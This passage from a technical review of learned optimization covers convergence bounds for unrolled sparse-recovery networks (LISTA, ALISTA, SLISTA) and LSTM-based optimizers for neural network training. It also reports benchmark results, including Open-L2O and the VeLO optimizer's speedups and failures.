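The constant C depends on A and s, so with noise the bound levels off at a value proportional to σ. The bound for LISTA-CPSS is at least as good, and its rate is strictly better in later layers if the signal is also large enough relative to the noise.

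The sparsity condition is strict. For a 250 × 500 matrix A, WᵀA has rank at most 250, but all 500 of its diagonal entries equal 1. This forces μ̃ to be at least about 0.045 for any such A and W, so the theorem covers only signals with at most 11 non-zero entries. The simulations used matrices of this size, but their signals had 50 non-zero entries on average. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why LISTA-CP recovered these signals well, with an error that fell roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

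Liu and colleagues kept the same conditions but assumed zero noise, and proved linear convergence with one coherence-minimizing matrix W in all layers and any scalars γ(k) between 0 and 2/(1 + r). Each layer then multiplies the bound by rγ(k) + |1 − γ(k)|, which is smallest at γ(k) = 1. In practice, ALISTA uses a matrix that minimizes the sum of squares instead of the largest entry, because that problem is easier to solve. The same proof works for this matrix if its own largest off-diagonal weight replaces μ̃, but the limit on s can then be tighter.

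They also proved a lower bound on the error. It holds when the support is random, the non-zero values are uniformly distributed, and no layer produces a non-zero entry outside the support. The smallest singular value of I − W_SᵀA_S must also be at least a positive number σ̄ for every possible support S, where W_S and A_S contain only the columns in S. With high probability, the error after k layers is then at least a small constant times ‖x*‖(σ̄/3ˢ)ᵏ, so no such network can converge faster than linearly. The bounds allow a wide range of speeds. With three non-zero entries, the factor per layer is σ̄/27 in the lower bound and 0.5 in the upper bound of the example.

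As with other capacity theorems, the upper bounds do not guarantee that training finds parameters that achieve them. In the proof, each threshold depends on the largest error at that layer over all permitted signals. Training instead minimizes the average error over a sample, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trained thresholds may let through some small false non-zero entries. Their evidence that training works is experimental. In a trained LISTA network, W₂ approached I − W₁A and the thresholds approached zero, as the theory requires. To get this result, they trained one layer at a time and repeatedly lowered the learning rate of the earlier layers.

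### Recovering the signal is not minimizing the Lasso

The theorems above measure the distance to the true signal, but ISTA minimizes the Lasso objective, whose solution generally differs from the true signal. For example, if a single coefficient of 1 is measured directly and without noise, and λ = 0.1, the Lasso solution is 0.9. Even an optimizer that minimizes the objective perfectly then has a squared error of 1%, or −20 decibels on the scale these papers use. A network trained on true signals can learn thresholds that go to zero and return a value much closer to 1. Part of its lead over ISTA therefore comes from being trained to recover the signal instead of minimizing the Lasso objective.

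Chen and colleagues examined this effect and found that ISTA converged quickly to an inaccurate signal when λ was large, and slowly to a more accurate one when λ was small. They also ran ISTA with a hand-designed schedule that starts at λ = 0.2 and halves it whenever the steps become small. This schedule eased the trade-off, so part of LISTA's gain is available without training. LISTA-CP was still much faster, which they attributed to its trained matrices. All methods ran for only 16 iterations, too few for FISTA's momentum to make a visible difference.

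Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, asked what happens when the goal really is to minimize the Lasso. They studied layers of the form

x(k+1) = η_βλ( x(k) − α Wᵀ(A x(k) − b) )

where training can choose W, α and β separately for each layer. Their theorem assumes that the columns of A have length 1 and are all different, and that the layer parameters converge as depth grows. It also assumes that the output converges to a Lasso solution uniformly over all inputs b, scaled so that the largest entry of Aᵀb is 1 in absolute value. The limiting parameters must then satisfy αW = βA. This turns the layer back into an ISTA step of size β, so the only thing left to learn in the deep layers is a step size.

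The proof uses inputs close to a single column of A. For b = A_j + δ, where δ is small and perpendicular to A_j, the Lasso solution is 1 − λ in coordinate j and zero elsewhere, whatever δ is. If a layer leaves this solution unchanged for every such δ, its output cannot depend on δ, so W_j must be parallel to A_j. In deep layers, solving the Lasso for every input therefore requires a W aligned with A and a threshold that stays at λ times the step size, whereas recovering signals requires thresholds that vanish and a W that keeps interference low.

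Ablin and colleagues used this result to propose SLISTA, which trains only one step size per layer. Steps longer than 1/L can work because only the curvature along the current non-zero entries matters. For a large random Gaussian matrix with four unknowns per measurement and 5% of the entries non-zero, their formula permits steps about 4.3 times as long. They trained the networks on the Lasso objective itself, with 64 measurements and 256 unknowns. SLISTA was best at λ = 0.8, where solutions are very sparse. At λ = 0.1, the longer steps were not available, and LISTA was best. ALISTA did not converge at either setting, as the theorem predicts for a matrix that is not aligned with A.

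### The Open-L2O tests

Open-L2O, the benchmark in the 2021 survey by Chen and colleagues, compares seven unrolled designs on sparse recovery. Each has 16 layers and was trained on 51,200 samples to match the true signals. Four of them are LISTA, LISTA-CP, LISTA-CPSS and ALISTA. The other three are GLISTA, which adds trained gates that adjust the size of the updates; LFISTA, which unrolls FISTA; and LAMP, which unrolls approximate message passing, another classical method. About 10% of the entries in each signal were non-zero, and the matrix A was the same in training and testing.

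| Setting | Size of A | Lowest error | Designs that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 256 × 512 | ALISTA | LFISTA, which did not beat LISTA |
| Noise at 1% of signal power | 256 × 512 | GLISTA | LAMP |
| Coherent matrix | 256 × 512 | GLISTA | ALISTA |
| Larger, no noise | 512 × 1,024 | ALISTA | LISTA, LISTA-CP, LFISTA, GLISTA |

The coherent matrix came from natural images and has many similar columns, so the entries of a signal interfere strongly. Designs that learned their matrices from data performed better on it than ALISTA, which learns only scalars. On the larger problem, by contrast, the designs with many trainable parameters became less accurate, while ALISTA, with 32, performed almost as well as at the smaller size. All seven designs are learned, so this test compares them only with one another, not with hand-designed methods.

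The Lasso test does include hand-designed baselines, and all its learned methods were trained on the Lasso objective. It used 12,800 training pairs, λ = 0.005, and two small matrices (5 × 10 and 25 × 50). At the larger size, LISTA and ALISTA again reached high precision in 16 layers, and they kept their lead when FISTA was run from their output. RNNprop, the only LSTM optimizer that worked at either size, was slower than ISTA and FISTA on the small problem and needed 1,000 iterations to reach a reasonably good solution. On the larger problem, it was faster than ISTA and about as fast as FISTA, but less precise.

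ALISTA may succeed on this benchmark but fail in the experiments of Ablin and colleagues because the problems differ. With no noise and λ = 0.005, the Lasso solution is usually very close to the sparse signal that generated the measurements, so a network that recovers the signal also comes close to minimizing the objective. Ablin and colleagues used penalties at least 20 times as large and random inputs that were not generated from sparse signals. Their theorem also concerns the limit of infinite depth and covers every input, while the benchmark tests networks of at most 16 layers on a narrow distribution of inputs.

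The recovery theorems assume exactly sparse signals, but real images are only approximately sparse. In the 2018 experiments by Chen and colleagues, unrolled networks still did well on a standard set of 11 images. The table shows image quality, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better), for two ratios of measurements to pixels.

| Method | 20% measured | 60% measured |
|---|---|---|
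| TVAL3, a hand-designed solver | 25.37 | 33.16 |
| Recon-Net, a general neural network | 27.18 | 32.44 |
| LISTA | 28.17 | 35.99 |
| LISTA-CPSS | 28.25 | 36.39 |

Most of the gain over the hand-designed solver comes from unrolling itself. Coupling the matrices and selecting the support add at most 0.4 decibels.

### When the measurement matrix changes

All the recovery theorems above assume a fixed matrix A, and the Open-L2O tests also keep A fixed. A scanner's matrix may stay the same for years, but in other applications the matrix drifts or differs from one problem to the next. ISTA and FISTA can use the new matrix directly, while a W trained for the old matrix may not suit the new one.

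Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding random noise to each entry of a 250 × 500 matrix. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.02 or 0.03, about a third or a half of the typical size of an entry. ALISTA and TiLISTA did worse than FISTA, even after training on data from perturbed matrices. A variant, Robust ALISTA, computes a new W for each perturbed matrix, using a small network that approximates the solver for W. It did much better than FISTA over the whole range of perturbations used in training and slightly beyond.

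*Ada-LISTA* (2020) also gives the network the matrix as an input along with the measurements. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) constructs a transformer that takes the measurement matrix as an input, and proves that it recovers the signal at a linear rate for every matrix that satisfies a stated assumption, even when the number of measurements varies within a certain range. The weights come from the construction, so this result is also about what a network can represent.

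*Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) tested an unrolled image-reconstruction network with random Gaussian matrices and with matrices based on the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Image quality was comparable or better with the cosine matrices. These results do not establish that a network trained on one kind of matrix can be used on the other without retraining. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a proof that unrolled networks are robust to shifts in the data when training includes descent constraints, which require the layers to make progress toward a solution.

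## LSTM optimizers for training neural networks

Unlike LISTA, most learned optimizers for training neural networks are model-free. Much of this work goes back to *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016). The paper's optimizer is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory from one step to the next.

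### One small network for every weight

Even a small neural network has tens of thousands of weights, and an LSTM that read all their gradients at once would need an enormous number of parameters. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead applied one small LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, to each weight separately. The same LSTM parameters φ serve every weight, but each weight has its own hidden state, which holds information about its earlier gradients. When the optimizee classifies images, one step works as follows:

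1. Backpropagation on a random batch of 128 images gives the gradient for each weight.
2. A fixed formula converts each gradient into two numbers of moderate size.
3. For each weight, the LSTM combines these numbers with the hidden state. It outputs a change to the weight and a new hidden state.
4. The optimizer multiplies the change by 0.1 and adds it to the weight.

This design can train networks of any size. Two weights with equal gradients can still receive different updates if their earlier gradients differed. Like Adam, however, the optimizer ignores how weights interact, and it needs far more memory. For each weight, it stores two numbers in each of 40 LSTM units, 80 in total, while Adam stores two running averages.

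The conversion in step 2 helps because gradients in different layers can differ by orders of magnitude, and neural networks tend to ignore small variations in their inputs. For a gradient ∇ and a constant p, which was 10 in all the experiments, the two inputs are

( log|∇| / p, sign(∇) ) if |∇| ≥ e⁻ᵖ, and ( −1, eᵖ∇ ) otherwise

Gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, for example, become (−0.23, 1) and (−0.69, 1). The formula's second case applies to gradients below about 0.000045 in magnitude and prevents the logarithm from going to minus infinity as the gradient approaches zero.

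Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained the optimizer to minimize the sum of the losses over runs of 100 steps, with equal weight on every step. To save memory, they used truncated backpropagation, splitting each run into 20-step segments. Each segment starts from the weights and hidden states at the end of the previous one, but the meta-gradient does not pass back into earlier segments. They also left out second derivatives by treating the optimizee's gradients as if they did not depend on φ, although φ affects the points at which the optimizer computes them.

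### The results of 2016

The baselines were stochastic gradient descent, RMSprop (which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size), Adam and Nesterov's method. Andrychowicz and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the step size) for each problem and left the other settings at their defaults.

The LSTM optimizer clearly beat these baselines on random quadratics with 10 unknowns. It also beat them at training a network to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 20 units and about 16,000 weights. The LSTM optimizer stayed ahead when training continued to 200 steps, and when the network had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer.

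The LSTM optimizer failed when the test network used a different activation function, the function that each hidden unit applies to its input. The optimizer was trained on a network with sigmoid units, which map any input to a value between 0 and 1. It was tested on a network with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

Training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, took two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers and another for the fully connected layers, because a single shared LSTM did not work well enough. With this pair, the network learned faster than with the baseline optimizers. In another experiment, an LSTM optimizer adjusted the pixels of an image so that it showed the content of a photograph in the style of a painting. The optimizer was meta-trained with a single style on images with 12,288 pixel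 values, and it still performed very well with a new style on images with 49,152.

These early demonstrations used small problems, and the MNIST runs were far shorter than ordinary network training. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, reproduced the MNIST optimizer and ran it for 10,000 steps. The loss stopped falling after about 400 steps and then rose dramatically, even though the network was the same one used in meta-training.

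### Why short training runs mislead the optimizer

Meta-training on short runs favors updates that pay off quickly. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this effect on quadratics with noisy gradients. The effect is easy to compute for a quadratic with two directions:

- The steep direction has curvature 1 and starts at its solution, but its gradient contains random noise with variance 1.
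- The flat direction has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and starts 10 units from its solution.

The starting loss is 0.5. A larger step size makes faster progress along the flat direction but adds more noise along the steep one. The best step size is about 0.01 for a single step but about 0.175 when held constant for 1,000 steps, because the noise levels off while the progress accumulates. After 1,000 steps, the expected loss is 0.41 with a step size of 0.01 and 0.06 with a step size of 0.175.

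In experiments on standard datasets, Wu and colleagues found that meta-training produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even with runs of 100 steps.

Truncated backpropagation can cause a similar bias within a long run. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) used meta-training to tune only Adam's learning rate for a small MNIST network. All runs had 10,000 steps, and the learning rate started at 0.001, close to the best value. Meta-training with short segments lowered the learning rate and made the result worse, while segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the learning rate and improved the result. The early part of a run strongly favored a higher learning rate, while later parts slightly favored a lower one. With severe truncation, the summed meta-gradients tended to point in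 the wrong direction.

### Why long unrolls make meta-gradients explode

Backpropagating through the whole run removes the truncation bias but makes the meta-gradient hard to use. If the optimizer is gradient descent with a learned step size α, the meta-gradient contains products of the matrices

I − αH(t)

where H(t) describes the curvature at step t. As on quadratics, such products can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

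Neural network losses also have many local minima, and a tiny change in the optimizer can change which one a run ends in. Metz and colleagues illustrated this with the function (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a local minimum at 0 and its global minimum near 3.5. They ran gradient descent with momentum from −1.2. The run settled at 0 with little momentum and reached the global minimum with somewhat more. After many steps, the final loss was therefore a nearly discontinuous function of the momentum setting, with extremely large slopes at the jumps.

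They found similar behavior when they trained a small neural network with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a difference of only 1%. All sources of randomness were the same in every run, but the networks were drastically different within 40 steps.

### Making the optimizer less sensitive to scale

An optimizer trained on a single problem can also memorize a step size that fails on problems with different curvature, as happened with the step sizes learned for quadratics.

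To prevent this, Lv and colleagues introduced random scaling, which replaces the optimizee f(θ) with f(cθ) during meta-training. For each training run, they draw a new vector c, with a random factor between about 0.05 and 20 for each weight. They also divide each starting weight by its factor, so the run begins at the same loss but with gradients of different sizes. The optimizer then has to infer a suitable step size from the gradients.

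Lv and colleagues combined random scaling with a new design, RNNprop. Its LSTM receives the gradient and a running average of past gradients, both divided by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves these inputs essentially unchanged. If the LSTM output a fixed multiple of the second input, the result would be Adam. A final function limits the change to each parameter to at most 0.1 per step.

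They also added a simple convex function of 20 extra variables to the optimizee. Early in meta-training, an LSTM optimizer tends to move around a neural network's loss surface without a clear direction. It can learn basic descent more easily on the convex function, and what it learns there applies to every weight because all coordinates share the same LSTM.

RNNprop's meta-training used only the 20-unit sigmoid network and runs of 100 steps. The table shows the average final loss over 100 runs when the activation function changed. Adam's learning rate was tuned.

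| Activation | 2016 LSTM | RNNprop | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (used in meta-training) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ReLU | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| ELU | 13.51 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Tanh | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The 2016 optimizer was best on the network it had trained on and much worse on the other three. RNNprop stayed slightly ahead of Adam on all four. In a test that removed parts of RNNprop, random scaling mattered most.

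RNNprop kept reducing the loss for 10,000 steps, but hand-designed optimizers overtook it in runs that long. Adam beat it only with learning rates between 0.004 and 0.01, so much of RNNprop's practical advantage was that it needed less tuning. The best hand-designed method beat RNNprop on two of three convolutional networks.

### A hierarchy of recurrent networks

*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska et al., 2017) changed the optimizer to a three-level design so that information could pass between weights. A recurrent network with only 10 units handles each weight. A network with 20 units handles each tensor, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and receives the average state of that tensor's per-weight networks. One global network, also with 20 units, receives averages from the whole model being trained. The upper levels send signals back down, so the optimizer can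 coordinate changes across layers while storing little for each weight.

Several of the optimizer's inputs come from hand-designed methods, including gradient averages over several time scales. The optimizer raises or lowers the current step length instead of outputting a new one. Meta-training starts from a random step length between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², which prevents the optimizer from memorizing a schedule.

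The meta-training problems included two-variable test functions, quadratics, logistic regression, and versions with noisy or mostly zero gradients, but no neural networks. The objective was the average logarithm of the loss, so a reduction from 0.01 to 0.001 counted as much as one from 1 to 0.1. To prepare the optimizer for long runs, Wichrowska and colleagues drew both the number of segments and their lengths at random. On average a run had about 51 segments of 250 steps, or nearly 13,000 steps, and some were much longer.

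The learned optimizer roughly matched tuned Adam and RMSprop on small neural networks. It also trained two large ImageNet classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, about as well as tuned optimizers did for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but then progress stopped. On Inception V3 the loss approached about 6.5, not far below the 6.9 cross-entropy of guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The optimizer was also much slower than Adam in wall-clock time when batches were small. The difference shrank with larger batches because computing the gradients then took up most of the time.

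### Smoothing the meta-gradient

Metz and colleagues kept long unrolls but changed the function that meta-training minimizes. If L(φ) is the average loss over a run, they minimized its average after adding random Gaussian noise to φ. This averaging smooths out the near-discontinuities. There are two unbiased ways to estimate the slope of the smoothed function:

- The reparameterization estimate g₁ backpropagates through runs with slightly altered parameters. It is accurate when L is smooth but varies wildly when meta-gradients explode.
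- The evolution-strategies estimate g₂ only compares the losses of the altered runs. Its accuracy does not depend on the slopes of L.

They combined the estimates according to their measured variances v₁ and v₂:

g = (g₁/v₁ + g₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

An estimate with 100 times the variance of the other therefore gets about 1% of the weight. Adjusting the weights mattered in practice because the variance of the reparameterization estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies early in meta-training, and about twenty orders of magnitude higher later.

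Metz and colleagues used an ordinary network instead of an LSTM as the optimizer. It had one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 parameters, and was again applied to each weight separately. Running averages of the gradient, supplied as inputs, replaced the learned memory. Over 5,000 meta-training updates, the researchers increased the segment length from 50 steps to 10,000.

The task distribution was narrow. Every optimizee was a three-layer convolutional network with about 20,000 weights, trained to distinguish 10 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in images of 32 × 32 pixels. The test classes did not appear in meta-training. The strongest baseline was a version of Adam whose eight settings, including learning-rate decay and regularization, were chosen from more than 2,000 combinations. The learned optimizer had a lower average loss on most of 100 test tasks. It processed 177 batches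 per second on a graphics card, compared with 278 for Adam, but still trained the networks faster in wall-clock time.

An optimizer meta-trained to reduce training loss did so quickly but overfitted, while one meta-trained on validation loss reached a lower loss on test images than the baselines did.

Fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps gave poor results, and those of 1,000 steps gave results that varied widely. Without the running averages, the optimizer failed to converge. The gain also depended on the type of optimizee. When the convolutional networks included batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, the learned optimizer beat Adam with a tuned learning rate in four of five meta-training runs. It did not beat the eight-setting version of Adam.

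### Longer training runs and imitation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, asked how much they could improve the original LSTM without changing its structure. They began meta-training with runs of 100 steps, then moved to 200, 500, 1,000 and so on. At each stage they tested the optimizer on runs of the next length, and they stopped when longer training runs no longer improved it. They kept the segments for backpropagation at 20 steps, so they could train the optimizer on later parts of a run without backpropagating through more steps at a time.

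They also trained the LSTM to imitate hand-designed optimizers. In about 30% of training rounds, Adam, stochastic gradient descent or Adagrad trained the optimizee, and the LSTM received the gradients from that run. Meta-training then penalized the squared difference between the LSTM's proposed updates and the hand-designed optimizer's updates. This discouraged erratic updates and tricks that work on only one optimizee.

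Trained with both the gradual schedule and imitation, the 2016 LSTM reached lower losses than RNNprop and the hierarchical optimizer on five test problems, in runs of 10,000 steps. It also beat Adam, RMSprop and stochastic gradient descent, with settings tuned by grid search, on the original MNIST network and a convolutional one. The schedule helped more on fully connected networks, while imitation helped more on convolutional ones. Training with the schedule also took less than a fourteenth as many optimizer steps as training on runs of 1,000 steps from the beginning. Training for longer on short runs alone could make the optimizer worse on long ones.

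These results suggest that much of the 2016 optimizer's weakness came from its meta-training. Other researchers have since developed more fixes for the problems that arise in long training runs. These fixes matter most when the network being trained is much larger.

### The Open-L2O tests

The benchmark in the 2021 survey by Chen and colleagues compares these optimizers in a common setting. One test uses variants of the Rastrigin function, a quadratic with regular ripples that create many local minima:

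f(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² − 10 Σ cᵢ cos(2πxᵢ) + 10n

Here n is the number of unknowns, and A, b and c are random. Meta-training used 1,280 such functions, and testing used 128 new ones with runs of 1,000 steps. The baselines were Adam, RMSprop, gradient descent and Nesterov's method, with settings chosen by grid search.

The 2016 LSTM, its retrained version, RNNprop and the hierarchical optimizer showed no clear advantage over these baselines. With two unknowns, almost every method ended at a loss between 5.5 and 6.0. With ten unknowns, the learned optimizers varied more from run to run. Only L2O-Swarm, which uses a population of LSTMs to move a group of points together, found clearly better solutions. It converged more slowly than most other methods and did more searching, since it explores from many points at once.

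The neural-network test is a harder check of generalization. Meta-training used runs of 100 steps from 10,000 random starting points on the 20-unit sigmoid network, which classified MNIST digits. Testing used runs of 10,000 steps on two different networks for the same task.

| Learned optimizer | 20-unit ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 LSTM | Worked only for a small number of steps | Diverged completely |
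| RNNprop | Matched or beat the hand-designed optimizers | Worked for fewer than 4,000 steps |
| Hierarchical optimizer | Matched or beat the hand-designed optimizers | Lasted longer than RNNprop but did not train the network effectively |
| Retrained 2016 LSTM | Best result late in the run | Best result late in the run |

The hand-designed baselines were more predictable. Adam and RMSprop reached similar losses on both networks, and both beat stochastic gradient descent. The losses of all four learned optimizers, including the retrained LSTM, fluctuated more as the runs went on. Chen and colleagues attribute the hierarchical optimizer's endurance to random scaling, but random scaling is a technique from RNNprop, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The hierarchical optimizer's training problems were also less varied in this test than in its original training set.

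Both test networks were small. At the time of the survey, memory limits made such optimizers barely usable on networks with more than a million parameters.

### What the optimizers had learned

An LSTM optimizer's strategy cannot be read directly from its parameters. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021) therefore studied how recurrent optimizers responded to different gradients. They trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks, with the gradient as its only input. The tasks were linear regression, a two-variable function with a curved valley (the Rosenbrock function), a small classification problem, and a convolutional network on MNIST.

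For a given hidden state, they plotted the change in a weight against the incoming gradient. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is set by the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and a change in the learning rate makes it steeper or flatter. They found several familiar techniques:

- **Momentum.** When the gradient is zero, the hidden state settles at a fixed point. Near this point, its behavior is approximately v(t+1) = βv(t) + αg(t) plus a constant, where g(t) is the gradient. This is the formula for momentum, with β controlling how long past gradients continue to matter. In some optimizers, β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and they performed no better than tuned momentum.
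- **Gradient clipping.** The line flattens at both ends, so a very large gradient cannot cause a very large change. The optimizer for the Rosenbrock function relied on this more than the one for linear regression, which rarely met gradients that large.
- **Learning-rate schedules.** In the optimizers for linear regression and MNIST, the hidden state drifts from its starting value toward the fixed point even without any gradient. The learning rate changes along the way.
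- **Adaptive step sizes.** A series of large gradients moves the hidden state to a region where the line is flatter. The effect resembles that of RMSprop, but the mechanism is new.

The MNIST optimizer also used lower learning rates for biases than for other weights, and higher learning rates in later layers. It may have distinguished the types of weight by the size of their gradients, but the only evidence for this is a correlation.

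A later analysis, *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), found that learned optimizers differ clearly from stochastic gradient descent and Adam but resemble Lion in some ways. Lion is an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. This fits the clipping result, since taking the sign also limits the effect of large gradients.

These mechanisms only partly explain the gains. On all four tasks, the learned optimizers beat momentum, RMSprop and Adam, each tuned over 2,500 combinations of settings. In their standard forms, these baselines include neither clipping nor a schedule, so part of the gain may come from combining known techniques and fitting them to the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not rebuild an optimizer from the mechanisms they found, a test that would have shown how much each one contributes.

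The measure of success also favored the learned optimizers. Meta-training minimized the average loss over the whole run, which depends heavily on the early steps, when losses are large. On linear regression, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss than momentum, but momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run.

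## VeLO, a general-purpose optimizer trained with 4,000 TPU-months

The LSTM optimizers and their early successors learned from narrow sets of small problems and often failed on networks unlike those used in meta-training. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google tried to fix this by meta-training VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer, on many more kinds of task, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation. A TPU-month is one month of work by one TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. VeLO is meant to train any neural network without tuning, and the user supplies only the planned number of training steps.

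### How VeLO computes an update

VeLO runs a 512-unit LSTM once for each weight tensor, and a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units once for each weight. A model has far fewer tensors than weights, so enlarging the LSTM adds little to the total computation, while enlarging the tiny network adds computation for every weight.

In the hierarchical optimizer of Wichrowska and colleagues, the upper levels passed signals to the lower ones as extra inputs. In VeLO, the LSTM determines the weights of the tiny network, a design called a hypernetwork. Meta-training produces a bank of tiny networks, and the LSTM outputs the coefficients for combining their weights. Each tensor can therefore have its own update rule, which can change during the run without increasing the computation per weight.

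One step works as follows:

1. VeLO updates its running averages of the gradient (over three time scales), the squared gradient and the training loss.
2. For each tensor, the LSTM receives summaries of these averages, the fraction of the run completed, and a signal pooled from all the tensors.
3. The LSTM outputs the combining coefficients and a step-size factor.
4. The resulting tiny network computes a change for each weight in the tensor. VeLO scales this change by the step-size factor and by the overall size of the tensor's weights.

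Unlike Adam, VeLO takes the loss and the planned length of the run as inputs, so it can respond when the loss starts to rise and can follow a schedule. In tests, its steps grew quickly at the start of a run and shrank near the end, much as they do under hand-designed warm-up and decay schedules. Step sizes for different tensors in the same network differed by as much as six orders of magnitude.

VeLO's update takes about 46 times as long per weight as stochastic gradient descent's, and VeLO needs about twice as much memory as Adam. Computing the gradients usually takes much longer than the update, so the increase in total training time ranged from minimal to 100%.

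### Meta-training on small random tasks

Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates tasks at random by choosing a type of model, a dataset, a loss function, and details such as width and activation function. The models include convolutional networks, autoencoders, recurrent networks, transformers for text and images, and small learned optimizers. The program varies the tasks further with random changes such as rescaling the weights, as Lv and colleagues did for RNNprop, delaying the gradients, or lowering the numerical precision. To save compute, it mostly selected tasks that a separate model predicted would run quickly.

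The 2018 optimizer of Metz and colleagues combined backpropagation with evolution strategies, while VeLO's meta-training used evolution strategies alone. Let L(φ) be the optimizee's training loss at the end of a run with optimizer parameters φ. For a random direction ε and a small number σ, the estimate is

[ L(φ + σε) − L(φ − σε) ] ε / 2σ

Each estimate takes two complete training runs with the same starting weights and the same data, so the difference in loss comes from the change in φ. Because losses on different tasks have different scales, Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging.

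VeLO's meta-training objective is the loss at the end of a training run, not the average loss over the run. This led to lower final losses, but the loss can level off or even rise midway and then drop sharply just before the end.

Meta-training took about four weeks on up to 4,000 chips and followed a curriculum. It began with small tasks and runs of 200 to 20,000 steps, moved to larger tasks, and ended with runs of up to 200,000 steps. Metz and colleagues adjusted the settings as they went. For example, when VeLO began to diverge on some test tasks, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the batch size. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and had enough compute for only one run at full scale.

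### Results on VeLOdrome

VeLOdrome is a test set of 83 tasks that Metz and colleagues designed by hand. Each takes less than an hour on one chip. They ran every optimizer for 10,000 steps and calculated how many steps Adam, with its best learning rate, needed to reach the same loss. If Adam needed 40,000 steps, the speedup is 4.

VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks. It was more than 4 times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW runs with different settings. NAdamW is a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

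The Adam baseline in this comparison had a constant learning rate, while VeLO had learned a schedule. Metz and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline, which was the best of constant-rate Adam, Adam with either of two decay schedules, and a variant called RAdam. They also extended the test set to 109 tasks by adding less common ones, such as training other learned optimizers. The speedups in the table appear to cover the extended set. OptList is a fixed list of settings for NAdamW, chosen to perform well across many tasks.

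| Optimizer | Runs per task | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | Median against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 0.03 | 3.25 | 7.10 | 2.18 |
| OptList | 10 | 0.76 | 1.60 | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| NAdamW | 1,000 | 1.47 | 2.70 | 7.74 | 1.75 |

VeLO has the highest median speedup over either baseline, and it needs only one run. But on about one task in twenty, constant-rate Adam reached VeLO's final loss in at most 3% of the steps. These failures add a lot to the total amount of training. If the training needed for each task is measured as the reciprocal of the speedup, capped at 10, VeLO averages 1.02, which means no saving over tuned Adam. NAdamW averages 0.35, but that excludes its 1,000 tuning runs.

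Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on six larger tasks from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes machine-learning benchmarks. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs in training loss on every task except training a graph neural network, where it was about as good as the median Adam run. VeLO initially beat Adam on German-to-English translation, but Adam did better when they increased its tuning search to 100 runs and varied more settings.

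### Failures that the VeLO paper reports

VeLO falls behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters, which are far larger than the models in almost all its meta-training tasks. On image transformers, it matched or beat a carefully tuned Adam at the smaller sizes but did worse at 300 and 650 million parameters. Many of its runs on a 100-million-parameter language model diverged until Metz and colleagues added weight decay. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable even with weight decay and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, although VeLO's batches were four times as large. Other researchers later tested VeLO against Celo2 and ELO, small learned optimizers applied to much larger models.

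VeLO also does poorly in long runs. When training a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did far better than tuned Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than in its shorter runs.

VeLO's meta-training runs all started from random weights, so the optimizer has trouble continuing from a partly trained network. When a run switched from Adam to VeLO, the loss jumped immediately. This limits VeLO's use for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. VeLO also did poorly at reinforcement learning. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk when trained with Adam but only to stand still when trained with VeLO.

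### The independent test

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads:

- Criteo, a recommendation model
- FastMRI, a network that reconstructs medical scans
- ImageNet, image classification with a ResNet-50
- OGBG, a graph network that predicts properties of molecules

The baselines were Adam, NAdam, NAdamW, heavy ball and Nesterov's method. Rezk and colleagues chose one default configuration for each and used it on every workload without tuning. The table compares VeLO's loss after a fixed number of steps with that of the best baseline.

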